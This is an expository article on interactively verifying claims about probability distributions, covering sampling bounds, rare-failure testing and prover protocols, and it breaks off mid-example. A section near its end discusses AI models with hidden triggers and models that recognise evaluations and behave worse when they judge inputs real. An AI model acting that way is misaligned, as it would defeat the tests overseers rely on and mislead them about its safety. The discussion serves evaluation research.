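# Interactive Verification of Claims about Probability Distributions

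## What a claim about a distribution is, and what it means to verify one

In interactive verification of distributions, a branch of theoretical computer science, a prover makes a claim about a probability distribution and a verifier checks it without trusting the prover. The verifier has much less data or computing power than the prover. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) opened the field by combining interactive proofs, in which a weak party questions a strong one about a computation, with distribution testing, in which an algorithm decides from samples whether a distribution has some property. Here, a distribution D assigns a probability to each of N possible outcomes, and N may be enormous.

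The claims in question look like these:

- "This model fails on at most one input in a million."
- "This data has 20 bits of entropy."
- "This circuit outputs 1 with probability 0.3."

The claim about the model has no meaning until someone states the distribution of the model's inputs. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. It is the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. A uniform choice among 2²⁰ outcomes, about a million, has 20 bits of entropy. The circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates that takes random bits as input, so its output is random too.

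A verifier who wants to know the circuit's output probability can estimate it by running the circuit 10,000 times on fresh random bits and counting the ones, which gives a standard error of about 0.005. The verifier doesn't have to trust anyone, but must draw every sample and do all the statistics. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million takes far more samples, and even a long run of tests without a failure gives only an upper bound on the rate.

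Certification is useful when someone else has already done the hard work of learning a distribution and has a reason to misreport the result. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, describe a rich company that can learn a distribution to high precision while its users cannot. A confidence interval that the company computes from its own samples protects those users against an unlucky sample, but not against a company that picked the samples. A certificate has to hold against every strategy a lying prover might follow.

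The circuit claim can even be proved exactly. A circuit with 10 random input bits has 1,024 equally likely inputs, so its probability of outputting 1 is a whole number divided by 1,024. That probability can't be exactly 0.3. An exact claim would be "307 of the 1,024 inputs give 1", which is a probability of about 0.2998. Because the circuit is fully specified, the count is a definite number, and a protocol can aim to catch a prover who is off by a single input. A verifier who sees only draws from a distribution can't verify a claim this exactly.

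### Why samples support only approximate claims

Total variation distance, also called statistical distance, is the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Suppose D gives four outcomes a, b, c and d probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and U gives each of them 0.25. The event "a or b" has probability 0.70 under D and 0.50 under U, a difference of 0.20. No other event has a larger difference, because a and b are exactly the outcomes that are more probable under D than under U. As Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2015) note in *On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing*, the distance always equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities, which here is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.20.

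Because the distance between D and U is 0.20, any rule that looks at one draw and answers "D" or "U" has at most a 0.20 higher probability of answering "D" when the draw comes from D than when it comes from U. With k draws, this difference is at most k times the distance. Suppose two distributions are one millionth apart, and a verifier wants to accept one with probability 2/3 and reject the other with probability 2/3. The verifier then needs a difference of 1/3, which takes at least about 333,000 draws. The number of draws needed grows without limit as the distance shrinks.

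A prover cannot help the verifier distinguish a distribution that satisfies the claim from a very similar one that does not. If the true distribution is the one that makes the claim false, a dishonest prover can send exactly the messages an honest prover would have sent about the other, and the verifier's only independent evidence is its samples. For example, the claim "exactly 1,000 outcomes are possible" may be false because of one further outcome with probability 10⁻¹², which a sample of practical size is very unlikely to include.

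### Completeness, soundness and the prover's powers

So the definitions allow for error. A property is a set of distributions, such as all those with entropy at least 20 bits, and D is ε-far from the property when its total variation distance from every member of the set is at least ε. A protocol must meet two conditions. Completeness means that if D has the property and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts with high probability. Soundness means that if D is ε-far from the property, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does. Chiesa and Gur set "high probability" at 2/3, which is only a convention, since repetition improves it. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) proves that running a protocol many times in sequence makes both kinds of error exponentially unlikely.

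Under these conditions, the verifier may either accept or reject when D lacks the property but lies within ε of it. Distribution testing is the same task without a prover, and it also allows either answer in this case.

A stricter version uses two thresholds. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) require the verifier to accept when D is within σ₁ of the property and to reject when D is farther than σ₂ from it. When σ₁ is above zero, the test is tolerant, meaning that it must also accept distributions that are close to the property but don't have it. A tolerant protocol can also check a claimed distance, as Herman and Rothblum (2025) explain in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*. If the prover claims that D is at distance δ from a property, the verifier sets the thresholds at δ and δ + ρ, and acceptance then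 supports the conclusion that the distance is at most δ + ρ.

How much of the verifier's randomness the prover sees matters a great deal. With private coins, the verifier keeps its random choices secret, so it can ask a question whose answer it already knows without the prover being able to tell which question that is. With public coins, the verifier reveals each random choice immediately. When the claim is about a distribution, the verifier's samples are also random, but the prover does not see them even in a public-coin protocol. The verifier's messages in such a protocol are purely random bits, independent of its samples, so, as Du and colleagues point out, we can assume that the whole conversation takes place before the verifier draws any samples.

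IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a polynomial-time verifier can check, with high confidence, by exchanging messages with a prover of unlimited power. The verifier may keep its random bits private. In AM, named for Arthur and Merlin, the verifier sends only public random bits and the prover then replies. Chiesa and Gur use AM more broadly, for public-coin testers with any number of rounds. Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that hiding the random bits adds essentially no power when the statement is about a known input. Chiesa and Gur proved that for distributions, hiding them can exponentially reduce the number of samples the verifier needs.

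A guarantee may also depend on the prover's computing power. A proof is sound against any prover, while an argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power, under a cryptographic assumption. Herman and Rothblum assume hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The survey *State of the Art Report* (2023) notes that a prover with more than polynomial time can break the underlying cryptography, and might still be fast enough in practice to produce a false proof that passes. But when the messages and the verifier's running time must stay well below N, arguments cover a wider range of properties than the known proofs do. Without that limit, a proof exists for every property. Chiesa and Gur's prover sends a description of the whole distribution, rounded to keep it finite, and the verifier tests its samples against that description.

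### Kinds of access

Herman and Rothblum observe that verification is impossible without access to the distribution. The prover could describe any distribution, and the verifier would have nothing to check the description against. Access can take several quite different forms, and the resources needed for verification depend heavily on which of them the verifier has.

Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2012), in *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*, and independently Chakraborty and colleagues, studied a verifier that can name a set of outcomes and receive a draw from D restricted to that set. For example, an inspector testing whether a lottery machine is fair can load all the balls or only some of them. Loading only some gives a draw from the restricted distribution if each ball's chances depend only on its own physical features. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023)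 instead describes an oracle that supplies draws and the exact probability of any outcome the verifier chooses. The last column of the table gives the number of draws or queries a verifier needs, with no prover, to tell the uniform distribution from one that is ε-far from it.

| Access | What the verifier can get | Where it might arise | Cost of testing uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Independent draws from D | Logs, surveys, purchased data | Order √N/ε² |
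| Pairwise conditional sampling | Also draws restricted to two named outcomes | An expert who can judge which of two outcomes is likelier | About 1/ε², whatever N is |
| General conditional sampling | Draws restricted to any named set | A lottery machine loaded with chosen balls | About 1/ε² |
| Samples with probabilities | Draws, and the probability of any named outcome | A statistical model that reports likelihoods | About 1/ε |
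| Circuit | The program that turns random bits into outcomes | A generator with open code | No more than with samples; 2ⁿ runs give an exact answer if it uses n random bits |

The 1/ε entry comes from the number of draws needed to find an outcome with probability above 1/N. If D is ε-far from uniform, it gives the set of all such outcomes at least ε more probability than the uniform distribution does. Each draw therefore lands in this set with probability at least ε, and when one does, the oracle's answer shows that the outcome's probability is above 1/N.

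Stronger access helps with some questions more than others. A pairwise query compares the weights of two outcomes, which is all that uniformity testing needs. It is a poor way to learn how many outcomes there are, because any two outcomes drawn from a uniform distribution have equal weights, whether there are 30 possibilities or 1,000. Biswas and colleagues proved that one such support-size problem takes order N^(1/3) pairwise queries. With conditional draws from arbitrary sets, any label-invariant property (one that survives renaming the outcomes, as entropy and support size do) takes only a power of log N draws, according to Chakraborty and colleagues. They also give an example of a property that needs order N conditional draws even with arbitrary sets.

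Having the circuit that generates a distribution is different in kind from having only samples, because the verifier can analyze the circuit as well as run it. For example, given circuits, questions about which of two distributions has more entropy can be efficiently converted into questions about whether two distributions are far apart. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues prove that no such conversion exists for parties who have only samples.

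Exact questions about a circuit can still be very hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Whether any input makes a circuit output 1 is a question in NP, because such an input is itself the certificate. A problem in #P is to count the solutions to a condition that can be checked quickly, and the circuit's exact output probability is such a count divided by 2ⁿ. Showing 307 inputs that give 1 proves that there are at least 307, but doesn't rule out more. With 200 random bits instead of 10, nobody could list the inputs.

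### What testing costs without a prover

The standard benchmark is testing whether a distribution is uniform from plain samples, and the simplest test counts repeated outcomes. It relies on the birthday effect. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even with 365 possible days, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, m draws form m(m−1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability equal to the sum of the squared outcome probabilities. That sum is 1/N for the uniform distribution over N outcomes and larger for any other distribution over them.

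With N = 1,000,000 outcomes, the uniform distribution is at total variation distance 0.5 from a distribution that is uniform over some unknown half of them. The second distribution produces matches at twice the rate. With 1,000 draws, the expected number of matches is 0.5 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the verifier learns very little from the count. With 10,000 draws, the expected numbers are 50 and 100, with standard deviations of about 7 and 10, and a threshold of 75 separates the two comfortably.

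With fewer than roughly √N draws, no other statistic would do better, and Canonne, Ron and Servedio explain why. When the half is chosen at random, a sample without repeats is a list of distinct outcomes in random order under both distributions, and with far fewer than √N draws there will almost certainly be no repeats. The number of draws needed, including the dependence on the distance ε, is of order √N/ε², and Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, proved that counting repeats achieves it. For N = 1,000,000 that is order 1,000 draws at a constant distance, and order 100,000 at distance 0.1. These figures omit a constant factor, which is large in their theorem. In the half-the-outcomes example the theorem requires 3.2 million draws, more than there are outcomes, though the arithmetic above suggests that 10,000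 are enough. Testing equality with any other fully described distribution takes at most a constant factor more draws than testing uniformity, and it can take far fewer when that distribution puts nearly all its probability on a few outcomes.

Exact uniformity is a strange thing to claim about real data, however. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons: the model may be misspecified, the measurements imprecise, or the records contaminated. Statisticians have also long complained about tests of exact equality. A tolerant test, which accepts distributions close to uniform, would be more useful, but counting repeats is badly suited to it. Shifting 1% of the probability in a uniform distribution over a million outcomes onto a single outcome moves the distribution only 0.01 from uniform, but it raises the expected number of matches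 in 10,000 draws from about 50 to about 5,000.

A better statistic can handle one heavy outcome, but in general any statistic needs order N/log N draws to tell "close to uniform" from "far from uniform" when the two thresholds differ by a constant factor. For N = 1,000,000 that is about 72,000 draws (with the natural logarithm), compared with about 1,000 for the exact version. Canonne, Jain and colleagues studied intermediate levels of tolerance and found that, with about as many draws as the exact test, a verifier can also accept distributions within about 1/√N of uniform, or 0.001 in this case, as long as the rejection distance is not itself tiny.

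Valiant and Valiant proved in *Estimating the Unseen* (2011) that estimating entropy and estimating support size both take on the order of N/log N samples. They gave an estimator that needs no more than this and showed that no estimator can use fewer. For properties like these, the only useful information in a sample is how many outcomes appeared once, how many twice, and so on. The naturalist Corbet gave R. A. Fisher such a list in the early 1940s, after two years of collecting butterflies in Malaya: 118 species seen once, 74 seen twice, 44 seen three times. Valiant and Valiant constructed pairs of distributions with very different entropy, or very different support size, whose lists are nearly indistinguishable until the sample reaches order N/log N. For support size, they also assume that every possible outcome has probability at least 1/N, because otherwise any number of outcomes could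 have an arbitrarily small total probability.

Order N/ε² samples are enough to test any property, because with that many the verifier can learn the whole distribution to within ε. For entropy and support size, a verifier working alone can improve on this by only a logarithmic factor. Help from an untrusted prover can reduce the number of samples the verifier itself must draw to roughly √N.

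## What sampling alone can show about a rare failure

Each run of a system either fails or doesn't, so a claim about its failure rate involves only two outcomes. N is 2, and resource requirements that grow with N don't matter here. The difficulty is that failures are very rare. Suppose a developer claims that an AI model fails on at most one input in a million. The verifier can run the model on inputs drawn from the stated distribution and check whether each run fails. The questions are how many runs the verifier needs and whether the developer can help reduce that number.

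### The bound from a clean record

If the failure rate is p and the runs are independent, n runs all succeed with probability (1−p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. To get an upper bound on p, the verifier finds the rate at which a clean record would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs the bound is about 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. For 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

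The 95% confidence is a soundness guarantee about the procedure. If the true failure rate is above one in a million, a verifier who requires three million clean runs will accept the claim at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true after three million clean runs, since that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

Completeness is a problem for this test. A system whose failure rate is exactly one in a million satisfies the claim, but it will almost certainly fail at least once in three million runs and be rejected. To pass 95% of the time, a system needs a true failure rate of about one in 58 million. The verifier can be fairer to honest developers by making more runs and tolerating a few failures. Each test in the table has at most a 5% chance of accepting a system whose failure rate is above one in a million.

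| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Failure rate at which a system passes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1 in 58 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 1 in 13 million |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 1 in 5.7 million |
| 10 | 17 million | 1 in 2.7 million |

The verifier has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for three million clean runs, sees a failure, and then extends the test to 4.7 million, it has given a bad system two chances to pass, and the 5% limit on the probability of passing a bad system no longer holds.

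### Intervals when some runs fail

When failures do occur, the verifier can give a lower bound on the failure rate as well as an upper one. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval consists of the rates compatible with the observed count. Its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have that same probability. Whatever the true rate is, an interval calculated this way contains it at least 95% of the time.

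Suppose an AI agent deletes files it should have left alone in 3 of 500 runs. The observed rate is 0.6%, and the exact interval runs from about 0.12% to 1.7%. The two ends differ by a factor of 14, so a verifier who wants to know whether the rate is below 1% has learned little. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly with so few failures, and here it gives a lower end slightly below zero.

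The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mostly on the number of failures observed. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each and found an average failure rate of 0.0007. A version with that rate would fail about 700 times, and the confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 0.00065 to 0.00075. To estimate a rate of one in a million with the same relative precision, a verifier would need about 700 million runs.

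### Why neither a better test nor a prover can reduce the number of runs

The clean-record test is crude, but no other test needs many fewer runs. Consider a perfect system that never fails and a flawed one that fails with probability p. The verifier must accept the first and reject the second, each with probability at least 2/3. The perfect system always produces a clean record, so the verifier must accept a clean record with probability at least 2/3. The flawed system produces a clean record in s runs with probability (1−p)ˢ, so the verifier accepts this system with probability at least (2/3)(1−p)ˢ. Soundness requires this to be at most 1/3, so (1−p)ˢ can be at most 1/2, which takes about 0.69/p runs.

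If p is one in a million, that is 693,000 runs. If the probability of each kind of error must be at most 5%, the same calculation gives about 2.94 million runs, only slightly fewer than the three million in the simple test.

Chiesa and Gur gave a short simulation argument that a verifier testing uniformity still needs order √N samples, even when a prover gives it a written proof of any length. Only one distribution over a given domain is uniform, and the verifier knows which, so it can write the honest prover's proof itself. This turns any such protocol into an ordinary test with no prover and the same number of samples, so the limits on ordinary tests apply. Canonne and colleagues point out that the argument also covers interaction, even with several provers who all hold the same distribution.

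The argument applies directly to a failure rate. Only one distribution over the outcomes "success" and "failure" assigns failure zero probability. The verifier knows this distribution completely, so it can work out how an honest prover for the perfect system would reply to each message and simulate the conversation itself. If some protocol could distinguish the perfect system from the flawed one with fewer than 0.69/p runs, the verifier could do so without a prover, which the calculation above rules out.

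Even if the developer sends inputs, outputs and explanations as well as a list of passes and failures, the extra information doesn't help a verifier who can only draw random runs. A dishonest developer can describe a repaired copy of the flawed system, identical except that every failing run succeeds. Only a failing run among the verifier's own samples would contradict that description. Keeping the verifier's random choices secret makes no difference, because the developer isn't trying to guess them.

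Chiesa and Gur say that any protocol for a nontrivial property typically needs at least order 1/ε samples, where ε is the distance at which the verifier must reject. The distance between the perfect system and the flawed one is exactly p, so ruling out a rare failure typically takes at least order 1/p samples. A protocol can't reduce that number by handling the domain more cleverly.

Access beyond random sampling would help. If the verifier can run the system on an input the developer chooses, a single failing input proves that the system can fail, but not how often, and no single input can prove that it cannot fail. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that use an AI model's weights, because they give the verifier evidence other than random runs.

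### What engineers concluded about safety-critical software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. A US aviation rule asked for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, even at this rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1.

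In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a requirement about ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a whole ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be about 114 years.

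Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and estimated how long it would take to find the last bug that must be fixed to reach the required failure rate. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the trend held far beyond the data. Common bugs show up early, while later ones are harder to find and fixing them lowers the failure rate less.

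Redundancy can lower a system's failure rate, but it is hard to verify by how much. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two or more of them fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. To verify independence, a tester has to look for joint failures, which must be as rare as the system failures the tester hoped to avoid measuring. Butler and Finelli consider joint failures that occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would probably not show one, and the engineers might then estimate a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one. Knight and Leveson's 27 versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same concern applies when a developer multiplies the failure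 rate of an AI model by that of a monitor that checks its outputs.

Some of these figures depend on flight software running continuously. The statistics require a certain number of runs, and the time this takes depends on how quickly a tester can make them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. A large developer could also collect three million short answers from a language model. Three million hour-long agent tasks would take 342 years of machine time, though many copies of the agent can run in parallel.

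In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They say that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the procedure that judges each output is correct. They also reject the view, which others had attributed to them, that a fixed numerical limit applies to all systems. What testing can support depends on the claim, the confidence required, and the resources available to the tester.

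### Starting from prior beliefs

So far the verifier has relied on the runs alone. A Bayesian verifier starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with each run. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to estimate the chance that a system with a long failure-free record will keep running without failure. They measured operation in hours and assumed a constant failure rate λ, with a flat prior that favors no value of λ over another. After t₀ hours without failure, the updated probability density of λ is t₀·exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over this density gives t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of surviving another t₀ hours is exactly 1/2.

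The result for separate runs is almost the same. With a uniform prior on p between 0 and 1, the probability that n clean runs will be followed by n more is (n+1)/(2n+1), which is just above one half when n is large. So after a million clean runs, a verifier with no other information should give roughly even odds that the next million will also be clean.

A more optimistic prior gives better odds, but it has to be very optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of surviving a million more. They tried several priors that lead to this conclusion. One required the observer to believe, before any testing, that the chance of surviving a million hours was 46%, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the prior.

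Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this problem. Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed it for assessors who know something about a system but can't justify a full prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ with probability 0.9", and then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with them could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives this worst-case result for the probability that a system will handle its next m inputs without failure, and proves that the worst prior puts all of its probability on a few failure rates.

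The most useful belief an assessor can have is that the system may be perfect. Suppose the assessor gives probability θ to a failure rate of exactly zero, and says nothing about how the remaining 1−θ is spread. After n clean runs, the worst prior puts all of the remainder on a single rate. Call that rate x, and let u = (1−x)ⁿ be the chance that a system with this rate would have produced the clean record. The probability of n more clean runs is then

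(θ + (1−θ)u²) / (θ + (1−θ)u)

A failure rate much higher than 1/n would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would be unlikely to cause one in the next n runs. The worst rate is in between. Minimizing over u gives u = √θ/(1+√θ), so the probability of n more clean runs is at least 2√θ/(1+√θ). This is 97% for θ = 0.9 and 83% for θ = 0.5. Even for θ = 0.1 it is 48%, about the same as under the flat prior, although the assessor has assumed the worst about everything else.

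A belief that the failure rate is merely low helps far less. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most one in a million, and wants to know the chance that the next million runs will be clean. Before any testing, that chance could be as low as 33%. A million clean test runs raise this lower bound to 36%. No amount of testing can raise it above 37%, because the rate could be exactly one in a million, and a system with that rate has only a 37% chance of completing a million runs without failure. To benefit from testing, the assessor must have justified beliefs about much lower rates, or about perfection.

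These beliefs must come from sources other than the tests. Salako and Muhammad list several possibilities, including successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a track record can add much. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success in the next project is (n+1)/(n+2), or about 92% after ten successes. But this assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

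An assessor would probably struggle to justify a high probability that a large AI model never fails. A high probability is easier to justify for a narrow kind of failure, or for a simple program that filters the model's outputs. If the developer provides the records and analyses behind θ, the verifier is again trusting the developer.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI models

These bounds assume that the runs are independent, but evaluators of AI agents often write a few scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose a verifier sees no failures in 1,000 runs, made up of 100 runs of each of ten scenarios. If failure depends mostly on random choices made during the run, the verifier has about 1,000 independent tests and an upper bound of 0.3%. If it depends mostly on the scenario, the verifier has only ten independent tests, and the upper bound is 26%. The verifier can't tell from these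 runs which case applies.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative method to tests whose outcomes may influence one another. Salako and Muhammad describe results from this line of work in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect.

Test inputs must also have the same distribution as the inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that operating systems, for example, have very different failure rates at different sites. If the inputs that cause failures are 100 times as common in real use as in the tests, the upper bound on the real failure rate is 300/n instead of 3/n. If those inputs never occur in the tests, there is no bound. The problem is worse for AI models because users keep finding new uses for them, and some deliberately search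 for inputs that cause failures. A model could also have a hidden trigger, a rare input that causes harmful behavior and that random tests would almost never include.

The verifier must then recognize the failures. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and if it consistently misses one kind of failure, the runs give no information about how often that kind occurs. False alarms are just as much of a problem when failures are rare. At a failure rate of one in a million, three million runs will contain about three real failures. A grader that wrongly flags one good run in a thousand will also produce about 3,000 false alarms, and someone has to check every flagged run carefully enough to find the real failures. A specification often settles what counts as a failure in conventional software, but two careful reviewers may disagree about a long answer to an open question.

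Finally, the system must behave the same way in the test as it does in use. Conventional software can violate this assumption too, but AI models can often tell from the content of a task that it is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from evaluations and those from real use. The score was the probability that a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

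That experiment asked the models directly, but models also mention unprompted that they might be in a test. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. This is probably an underestimate of how often the model recognized a test, since it could do so without mentioning it. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but when Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of the evaluations.

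How much a model's ability to recognize tests weakens the bound depends on which tests it recognizes. If it recognizes a random 13% of them and never fails in those, the upper bound rises only from 3/n to about 3.4/n. The bound fails completely if the model recognizes every test input as a test and misbehaves only on inputs that look real to it. It then passes every test, as a perfect system would, so running more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish the two.

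## Testing a distribution with help from an untrusted prover

A prover can't reduce the number of samples needed to verify a low failure rate, because that number depends on how rare the failures are. Testing a distribution also takes more samples as its number of outcomes, N, grows, and a prover can reduce this part. The size of the reduction depends on how the two parties communicate. Chiesa and Gur compared interaction with public coins (AM), interaction with private coins (IP), and a written proof (MA, for Merlin–Arthur), in which the prover sends one message and the verifier sends nothing. In all three models the prover knows the distribution D completely, but the verifier's messages can depend on its samples only with private coins.

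The two measures of a protocol's efficiency are the number of samples the verifier draws and the number of bits the parties exchange. For a written proof, the number of bits exchanged is the length of the proof.

A verifier that only reads a proof hardly needs coins, because its samples are already random. It can draw two samples and record 1 if the first is larger, 0 if the second is larger, and nothing if they are equal. Both orders are equally likely whatever D is, so each recorded bit is a fair coin flip. Chiesa and Gur proved that a verifier can replace its coins this way using only order log N extra samples, for a fixed distance ε. Coins become important when the verifier also sends messages to the prover.

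### A written description of the whole distribution

In the written proof that works for every property, the prover lists the probability of each outcome, rounded down to a multiple of some small unit. The verifier then takes three steps:

1. It finds the distribution D′ closest to the list, since the rounded numbers may not add up to 1.
2. It checks by calculation that D′ is within ε/2 of the property.
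3. It draws order √N/ε² samples and tests whether D is equal to D′ or more than ε/3 away from it.

Suppose D is ε-far from the property. Then the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever list the prover sends. If D′ is within ε/3 of D, it is at least 2ε/3 from the property and fails the check in step 2. If D′ is farther than ε/3 from D, the test in step 3 rejects with probability at least 2/3.

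The rounding creates a problem for the honest prover because it makes D′ slightly different from D. But a difference much smaller than 1/s barely affects a test that uses s samples, so the prover can round to a unit of order ε²/N^1.5. For a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, that is about 37 bits per outcome if we ignore constant factors, and the whole proof is less than five megabytes.

With this proof, the verifier needs on the order of √N samples for any property at a fixed distance. For entropy and support size over a million outcomes, that is about 1,000 samples instead of 72,000, ignoring constant factors. Some distributions can be tested with fewer. The number of heads in a million fair coin tosses has about a million possible values, but nearly all the probability is on a few thousand of them. Testing whether D equals this distribution takes on the order of N^(1/4) samples, or about 32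 ignoring constant factors.

Biswas and colleagues point out that a verifier with pairwise conditional sampling can carry out step 3 with order √(log N)/ε² queries, but the proof stays the same length.

For some claims, the verifier needs far fewer than √N samples, even if it can only draw plain samples. Suppose the claim is that at most 500,000 of 1,000,000 possible outcomes have nonzero probability. The prover lists these outcomes, and the verifier rejects if any of its samples is not on the list. If D is 0.1-far from the property, every list of 500,000 outcomes misses at least 0.1 of the probability, so the verifier rejects with probability 69% after 11 samples and 96% after 30. The number of samples doesn't depend on N, but the list has up to 500,000 entries.

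### Why a short written proof saves little

Chiesa and Gur proved that short proofs can't save many samples, although a proof of a few hundred bits would be more convenient than a list of half the domain. If a verifier with a p-bit proof needs s samples, and the best test without a prover needs s′, then p·s is at least of order s′.

This is because a verifier with no prover can try every possible proof itself. If the proof has 10 bits, there are 1,024 possibilities. The verifier draws enough samples to repeat the protocol's check many times and take a majority vote, so that when D is far from the property, any given proof has at most a 1 in 3,072 chance of passing. It then checks all 1,024 proofs against the same samples and accepts if any passes. If D has the property, the honest proof will very probably pass. If D is far from the property, the chance that any proof passes is at most 1,024/3,072,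 or 1/3.

The chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, so order p repetitions are enough to handle all 2^p proofs. The verifier then uses order p·s samples in total and no prover, so p·s can't be much smaller than s′. Trying 2^p proofs may take an impractical amount of computing time, but the bound applies only to samples.

For support size over a million outcomes, where s′ is of order 72,000, a verifier given a 100-bit proof still needs at least order 720 samples. The smallest conceivable total of proof bits and samples comes from using about 270 of each. In general, a written proof can reduce this total to order √s′ at best.

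The argument depends on reusing the same samples for every proof. This works because the verifier can't control which outcomes it draws, so its samples don't depend on the proof. A verifier checking a long string of bits, however, can read the proof before deciding which parts of the string to inspect, so it may inspect different parts for different proofs. Chiesa and Gur note that for such inputs, even a proof of logarithmic length can save an exponential number of queries.

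Between the two extremes, a verifier can sometimes use a longer proof to draw fewer samples. Call an outcome isolated if neither of its neighbors can occur, and suppose every outcome that can occur has probability at least 1/N. A prover claims that at least k outcomes are isolated, and the verifier must reject if at most k/2 are. The prover names k outcomes, and the verifier rejects if it draws a neighbor of any of them. If at most k/2 outcomes are isolated, at least half of the named outcomes have a neighbor that can occur. These neighbors have a total probability of order k/N, so order N/k samples will probably include one. A proof ten times as long therefore lets the verifier draw a tenth as many samples. For this problem, the product of proof length and sample count is about N, but the best known lower bound on that product is only about √N. Chiesa and Gur left this gap open.

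### The isolated-elements protocol

A verifier that keeps its coin flips secret from the prover can use both few samples and little communication. Chiesa and Gur showed this for the claim that no two consecutive outcomes can both occur.

For example, if the domain is the numbers 1 to 10 and D is uniform over 2, 4, 7 and 9, the claim is true. The verifier draws a few samples and flips a secret coin for each one to decide whether to add 1. It sends the resulting numbers to the prover and asks for the originals.

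| Sample | Secret coin | Number sent | What the prover can infer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Add 1 | 5 | It was 4 or 5, and 5 can't occur | 4 |
| 9 | Leave | 9 | It was 8 or 9, and 8 can't occur | 9 |
| 2 | Leave | 2 | It was 1 or 2, and 1 can't occur | 2 |
| 7 | Add 1 | 8 | It was 7 or 8, and 8 can't occur | 7 |

If the verifier sends x, its original sample must have been x or x−1. These are consecutive, so if the claim is true, only one of them can occur. An honest prover can therefore always identify the sample, so the verifier always accepts.

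Now suppose D is uniform over 2, 3, 6 and 7. Its distance from the property is 0.5, because any distribution with the property must leave out either 2 or 3, and either 6 or 7. When the verifier sends a 3, the original was equally likely to be a shifted 2 or an unshifted 3, and knowing D doesn't help the prover decide between them. The same is true of a 7. The other numbers the verifier might send (2, 4, 6 and 8) each have only one possible original.

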